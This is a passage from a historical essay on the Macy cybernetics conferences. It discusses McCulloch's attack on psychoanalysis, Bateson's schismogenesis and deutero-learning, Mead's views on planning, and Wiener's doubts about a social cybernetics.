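Lawrence Kubie, the group's psychoanalyst, had trained as a neurologist. In 1930 he proposed that nerve impulses might travel round closed circuits in the brain, an arrangement McCulloch and Pitts later used to represent memory. At the first conference he spoke about neurosis and how neurotic people repeat behaviour against their own interests. His references to "energy", in Freud's sense of a mental force that builds up and needs release, led to a long discussion. Kubie continued to give talks on psychoanalysis despite continued criticism from Pitts and other scientists. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, by 1949 McCulloch criticized psychoanalysis so harshly that he was alienating some of the psychologists and psychiatrists he knew.

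McCulloch (1953) made the case against psychoanalysis in *The Past of a Delusion*, a talk to the Chicago Literary Club whose title mocked Freud's *The Future of an Illusion*. He had worked as a doctor at Bellevue Hospital in New York, and part of his argument was clinical. He wrote that two-thirds of neurotics get well with almost any treatment or with none, so an analyst's successes prove little without a comparison, and that analysts would not tell other doctors how many of their patients recovered. He also accused analysts of controlling Chicago's teaching hospitals, where he said nobody could become a resident in psychiatry without their approval. Trainees first had to undergo analysis, pay for it, and come to accept its doctrines. Heims might have seen the analysts McCulloch described as an elite group.

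McCulloch's deeper objection was that psychoanalytic data depend on psychoanalytic theory. He argued that patients' free associations are not free, because the analyst's expectations guide them, as an inquisitor's questions produce the heresy he is looking for. Using the language of feedback, he said that the thing the analyst wants to understand is "coupled back through us", so the analyst changes it by studying it. He also rejected the Freudian account of energy on physiological grounds. A nerve impulse gets its energy from the nerve, not from whatever excited it, so a feeling cannot pass its force along the brain like water in a pipe.

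The argument about energy was strong. The argument about data was too broad, since McCulloch himself called this coupling the curse of "all attempts to understand things social". His objection therefore applied to the anthropologists at his own conferences as much as to Kubie. It also applied to everyone else if, as he and Pitts held in their 1943 paper, every observation depends on the observer's own nerve net. Kubie himself had discussed the analyst's effect on the patient at the sixth conference, where Wiener compared it with measurement in physics. The Society knows of no other explicit discussion of the observer in the series. In the late 1960s and 1970s, von Foerster and others made the observer the central problem of a "second-order" cybernetics.

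Psychoanalysts look for the origins of a symptom in the patient's past, and the 1943 model conflicted with this practice. McCulloch and Pitts told psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary". This is correct in a net, because the present state of all the units determines their next state. But no psychiatrist has ever known the state of every neuron in a patient's brain, so what happened to the patient ten years ago may be the best available evidence of the patient's condition now. The model also didn't explain what a compulsion means to the person who has it, although most of McCulloch's objections applied to Kubie's way of answering that question.

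When McCulloch described what should replace Freud, however, he pointed to medicine and did not mention logical nets. In the 1920s a fifth of the insane had suffered from syphilis of the forebrain, which doctors could now treat. Nearly half the patients in mental hospitals across part of the American South had been ill from a lack of the vitamin nicotinic acid, until a change of crops improved their diet. He expected chemistry to do the same for schizophrenia. In the same essay, he wrote of patients with senile psychoses that the public should "waste no tears on them", and recommended praying for their speedy death or legalizing euthanasia.

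McCulloch's demand for evidence has held up better than his verdict on talking as a treatment. The psychologist Hans Eysenck published a similar two-thirds figure in 1952, and the dispute led to better trials. In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined 375 controlled studies of psychotherapy and counselling and found that the typical treated person was better off afterward than 75 percent of the untreated. Their result covered many kinds of therapy, so it doesn't vindicate Freud's theory, which lost most of its hold on American psychiatry over the following decades. The first effective drug for schizophrenia, chlorpromazine, reached American hospitals in 1954.

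### Three replies to Heims

According to Fredrikzon, the media historian Claus Pias, who edited the complete transactions, does not contest Heims's detailed arguments but focuses on what the members asked about knowledge and the digital. Pias traces cybernetics to three models: McCulloch and Pitts's logic, Claude Shannon's theory of information, and the account of goal-seeking behaviour by Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow. He argues that all three assume the world can be divided into discrete states. His publisher, diaphanes, values the meetings as "interdisciplinary negotiations about an emerging epistemology" rather than for finished results.

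This answers anyone who concludes from Heims that the meetings were intellectually poor, but it does not answer the charge of distortion. Pias partly agrees with that charge, because he thinks the digital picture required people to forget the continuous "in-between" of things, which is close to what Köhler was defending. Shapiro, summarizing Pias in *Claus Pias on First-Order Cybernetics*, also connects the early movement with a belief in technocratic government that would take judgment and debate out of politics, a point on which Pias and Heims agree.

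Jean-Pierre Dupuy challenges the standard by which Heims judged the group. In *The Mechanization of the Mind*, he treats the conferences as the beginning of a physical science of mind and a neglected ancestor of cognitive science. If the members were mainly trying to explain thinking, their thin contribution to sociology is not a great failure. This reading supports Müller's doubts about the second title of Heims's book. It is less able to excuse McCulloch's treatment of Köhler and Kubie, who also had theories of mind and had come to discuss them. Dupuy still thought the cyberneticians had missed important opportunities.

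Historians who have studied McCulloch's other work object to the picture of him as a logician who mistook people for circuits. Powers (2020), in *The Cybernetic Origins of Life*, describes a "biological, medical cybernetics" that grew out of his experience as a clinician and experimenter and treated the brain as pharmacological as well as digital. His essay on Freud supports her account. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, suggest that the Ratio Club, a British dining club with many members from brain research and engineering, may have suited him better than the sprawling Macy group. McCulloch joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1952. There he, Gesteland and colleagues investigated whether neurons in the central nervous system pass on signals by direct conduction or through a chemical. *Neurophysiology* acknowledges that their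 data could not yet settle the question for vertebrates. The *Introduction to Volume I* of his collected works calls the 1943 theory "certainly wrong" but compares it to Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, an error that "contains the seeds of a new theory".

McCulloch's physiological studies rebut the charge that he ignored the body. In 1959 he and Pitts, with Jerome Lettvin and Humberto Maturana, published recordings from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. Some fibres responded to small dark objects moving across the frog's view, so the eye was picking out features before the brain received any signal. But McCulloch's knowledge of physiology makes it harder to excuse his conduct in 1947, when he and Pitts faulted Köhler for theorizing without evidence. Four years earlier, McCulloch had acknowledged in print that neurons' thresholds drift and that chemistry matters.

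## Mead and Bateson: anthropologists among the engineers

Unlike McCulloch, who came to the Macy meetings with a theory and looked for minds it could explain, Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson came with years of observations and no theory that satisfied them. They were married until 1950 and had done fieldwork together in Bali and New Guinea. According to Montagnini's *Looking for “scientific” social science* (2007), Bateson already thought circular causality was central to social theory and hoped that Wiener and his colleagues would help him clarify it. Mead said in a 1968 address that she had valued cybernetics as a language that members of many disciplines could use to talk to one another.

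### Schismogenesis

Bateson coined the word "schismogenesis" in 1935, after fieldwork among the Iatmul of New Guinea's Sepik River. He meant a process in which two people or groups drive each other to extremes through their reactions. In the symmetrical form, both sides do the same thing, as when rival clans boast. In the complementary form, they do opposite things, as when one side's dominance encourages the other's submission, which encourages more dominance.

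When one clan boasts, the second hears a challenge and boasts a little louder. The first clan takes this as a challenge in turn and boasts louder than it did the first time, so the boasting can escalate even if neither clan wants it to. This cycle is an example of positive feedback because its output returns as input and enlarges the original deviation.

The table uses invented numbers for the strength of each boast. In the first row, every boast is a fifth stronger than the one it answers. The second row adds a restraint that makes the reply to any boast above 15 only half as strong as that boast.

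| Boast | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback only | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 29.9 | 35.8 |
| With negative feedback | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |

Bateson knew in the 1930s that something must keep such rivalries from tearing every society apart. He suggested that a small amount of the opposite pattern might be enough. He wrote that an English squire who plays in the village cricket match once a year may disproportionately improve his uneasy relations with the villagers. But this did not explain why the opposite pattern should appear at the right time or in the right amount. Negative feedback explains both, because the escalation itself triggers the restraint. In the second row, the boasting keeps rising and falling but can never pass 18, however long the clans continue.

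In the foreword to his collected essays, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) wrote that *Naven*, his 1936 book on the Iatmul, had taken him to the edge of cybernetics, but he "lacked the concept of negative feedback". He added the concept in an epilogue to the 1958 edition. In the naven ceremony, a man honours a feat of his sister's child by dressing in filthy women's clothes and playing the fool. Bateson proposed that this complementary display held the symmetrical rivalry between clans in check.

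Bateson's proposal is plausible, but a thermostat regulates a room only because it responds to the temperature. To regulate rivalry, naven ceremonies would have to become more frequent or more elaborate as rivalry grew. A naven follows a feat such as a first kill, however, and Bateson had no measurements showing that feats increase with rivalry.

The cricket match raises a different problem, close to Heims's complaint about social science. The match makes everyone more comfortable, but the squire keeps the land. An analyst who looks only for what keeps a relationship stable has no reason to ask whether the villagers deserve better terms.

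### Heims on Bateson and Mead

Heims admired Bateson's exchange with Wiener. In his 1977 article "Gregory Bateson and the Mathematicians", written long before his book, he called it fruitful and found Bateson's dealings with von Neumann much less fruitful. He argued that Bateson and Wiener had compatible premises about what is significant in science, whereas Bateson's and von Neumann's conflicted. Heims also described the three men's later public roles. Von Neumann became a high-level government adviser, Wiener explained science and technology to the public, and Bateson became a figure of the counterculture.

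The conflict with von Neumann was over game theory, which analyses how players with fixed preferences should choose when the result depends on everyone's choices. *Schizophrenic Techniques*, an essay on cybernetics and the human sciences, includes part of a letter that Bateson sent Wiener in 1952. Bateson feared that applying the theory would strengthen the players' "competitive premises" and make it harder for them to imagine other ways of dealing with each other. This is another case of schismogenesis, but here the theorist contributes to it. A government that plans on the assumption that its rival is ruthless may give the rival reason to become so. Bateson's fear was a conjecture, and game theory could not settle whether he was right, because it takes the players' preferences as given.

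Heims treated Bateson's thinking as an alternative to von Neumann's, but not to cybernetics itself. Bateson based his holism on Wiener's circuits. In one of his examples, a man felling a tree aims each stroke by the shape of the cut left by the last. Bateson argued that the thinking belongs to the whole circuit of tree, eyes, brain, muscles and axe, so an account of the brain alone would leave out part of it. In his and Mead's 1976 interview with Stewart Brand, reprinted in *News That Stayed News* (Kleiner and Brand 1986), he contrasted engineers, who stand outside a box and study its inputs and outputs, with Wiener, who was inside the box. McCulloch's model falls between these positions, since his nets contained loops but did not extend beyond the brain.

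Heims counted the "double bind" among the ideas in these exchanges. Bateson and three colleagues proposed in 1956 that schizophrenia could develop in someone who repeatedly receives contradictory messages from a person they depend on, and who can neither point out the contradiction nor leave. For example, a mother might stiffen when her son hugs her, then ask whether he no longer loves her. The hypothesis influenced family therapy, but later researchers struggled to agree on which conversations contained a double bind, and did not establish that it causes schizophrenia. The double bind would do badly by the standard Heims applied to much of the group's social science, so his sympathy for Bateson seems to rest more on the kind of questions Bateson asked.

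Heims's view of Mead is harder to establish. The preface to *The Cybernetics Group* singles out neither anthropologist, and the publisher's description that dusan reproduced merely lists her among the "luminaries". The case for placing her closer to expert social management comes from her career. She worked for the international mental health movement, and after Ruth Benedict's death in 1948 she took over a Columbia University study of national cultures funded by the Office of Naval Research. In 1951 she published *Soviet Attitudes Toward Authority*, a study for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. These facts show whom she was willing to advise, but not how Heims judged her, and they are weak evidence of how much power she thought experts should have.

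### Wiener declines

Mead and Bateson urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to the social side of cybernetics because the problems of the day were pressing. He refused in the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948). He agreed that communication holds a society together and that feedback plays an important part in it, but he did not share their hope that such work could soon have much effect on what he called the diseases of society.

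Wiener's first reason was statistical. A reliable average needs a long run of observations under constant conditions, and social conditions keep changing. He saw little use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap.

A small calculation, again with invented numbers, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a yearly quantity varies randomly around its true average with a standard deviation of 10, independently each year. The typical random error in an average of n years is then 10 ÷ √n, so halving the error takes four times as many years. Now suppose an invention raised the true average from 50 to 60 sixteen years ago, and a statistician wants to know today's true average.

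| Data used | Typical random error | Error from mixing old and new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 years | 5.0 | 0 |
| Last 16 years | 2.5 | 0 |
| All 100 years | 1.0 | 8.4 |

Using the whole century, the longest series, gives the smallest random error but the worst estimate. The expected average is (84 × 50 + 16 × 60) ÷ 100 = 51.6, which is 8.4 too low.

Wiener's second reason was that observers disturb what they study. He argued that the precise sciences had succeeded where the observer and the phenomenon are well isolated. An astronomer cannot move a star by looking at it, but a study of the stock market is likely to upset the market. He doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had visited would ever be quite the same afterward. He concluded that much of the study of society would have to keep using the narrative method of historians.

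Wiener's statistical objection is strong against forecasting an economy from its past, but weaker against other kinds of social research. Lazarsfeld could question thousands of people in a single month, so he didn't need data covering many years. Wiener himself allowed that figures from before and after the introduction of salvarsan, a drug for syphilis, could help someone studying the drug's effects. Reformers, too, often want to know what effect a change has had. Even if Wiener is right, schismogenesis can still describe how rivalry grows, though it would be hard to calculate when a particular rivalry will get out of hand.

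Heims's preface does not appeal to Wiener's refusal to lead a social cybernetics, although a mathematician's warning would support his doubts about social scientists who borrowed the prestige of mathematics. His 1977 article does not present Wiener and Bateson as opponents, and it describes how Wiener's ideas proved useful to Bateson. In Heims's account, Wiener suggested in 1946 that information and communication might become central concepts for psychoanalysis, and Bateson, with the psychiatrist Jurgen Ruesch, connected this vague idea to clinical practice.

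### Planning without a blueprint

In a 1942 paper on democratic values, Mead raised the problem of the observer before Wiener did. She wanted social scientists to include themselves in their experimental material. She also warned that anyone who works toward a defined end for society is committed to "the manipulation of persons, and therefore to the negation of democracy". She thought planners should choose only a direction and leave the destination open.

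Bateson replied to Mead in "Social Planning and the Concept of Deutero-Learning". He saw that her advice sounded paradoxical, since it asked people to give up purpose in order to achieve a purpose, and he answered with an idea from experiments on learning. Someone who memorises one list of nonsense syllables after another gets better at memorising such lists. The person learns not only each list but also how to learn, which Bateson called deutero-learning.

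He thought people also pick up expectations about the world in this way. In Pavlov's experiments, a dog gets food after a signal no matter what it does, so it learns to watch for signs and wait. An animal that gets food for pressing a lever learns that its actions can bring results. Citizens likewise learn from how a government treats them, whatever its goals. If planners manipulate people to bring about a democratic society, those people get used to being manipulated. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, Bateson brought up the distinction again at the first Macy meeting and asked whether computers could learn, or learn to learn.

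This exchange is the best evidence against calling either of them a technocrat. They had seen the danger that later critics found in cybernetics, and had described it plainly before the meetings began. But Mead's solution still left a great deal to experts. She wanted to use scientific methods to control the process of change, and choosing the direction of change can be as contentious as choosing its end point. A government that promotes larger factories or smaller families has made a political choice even if it never sets a final target.

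Mead's war work followed her principle only in part. As executive secretary of the Committee on Food Habits, she recommended that emergency kitchens cook plain foods separately with little seasoning except salt, and serve condiments on the side, so people from different backgrounds could eat in their own way. Her offal study with Lewin fits the principle less well, because the committee had already chosen the answer.

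Bateson's war work departed from it much further. He served in South and Southeast Asia with the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. The historian Carleton Mabee described in 1987 how Bateson helped run a radio station that posed as Japanese and exaggerated Japan's official propaganda to discredit it. The anthropologist David Price, who obtained agency files for a 1998 article, reported on a paper Bateson wrote in 1944 about relations between colonial rulers and their subjects. In it, Bateson applied the idea behind the squire's cricket match to colonial rule, recommending that the rulers encourage and admire native culture. Price read this as advice on keeping control.

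Bateson came out of the war distrustful of applied social science, while Mead went on advising governments. The contrast between Bateson the holist and Mead the manager therefore describes them after 1945. During the war, Bateson did the more manipulative work, using his own theories. Both were opposing fascism then, and neither needed cybernetics or fear of a congressional committee to offer the state their expertise.

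### Exceptions and tangents

At the conferences, Mead and Bateson did more objecting than planning. Samuel Gerald Collins, an anthropologist at Towson University, finds them especially talkative in the transcripts, which he admits are incomplete. He argues that their most frequent contribution was the "anthropological exception", his term for a case from fieldwork that contradicts a claim about all human beings. When Kubie generalised about human psychology, Mead told him that in some other cultures "you don't necessarily find that same contrast", but he carried on as before.

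In 1950 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described how far engineers can distort speech before listeners stop understanding it. Mead asked whether this was a kind of translation, and then what translation is. She pointed out that some people group all the European languages together, so learning another one seems ordinary to them, while learning Hawaiian or Japanese seems a different kind of task. Other members added their own stories, and the discussion moved far from Licklider's graphs.

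Collins concedes that this did little for Licklider's work or for a unified science. He suggests that Mead and Bateson, at least, may not have been aiming for consensus, and that they contributed by preserving differences among people who wanted a single vocabulary. This is generous to them, since both had come looking for a common theory. It also treats two different kinds of intervention as the same. Mead's remark to Kubie tested his claim, and he owed her an answer. Licklider had made no claim about how people classify languages, so her question to him changed the subject without challenging his results. Hayles reports in *How We Became Posthuman* that Gerard found the meetings' constant tangents intensely frustrating.

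Mead and Bateson also complained of being misunderstood. In the 1976 interview they said that Lewin's version of feedback, a report to a group on what it had done, had been taken up at international conferences and remained in use there. They were right that a report is not feedback by itself, but it closes the loop if it leads the group to change its behaviour. Lewin's usage was mistaken only when nobody checked whether the group had changed.
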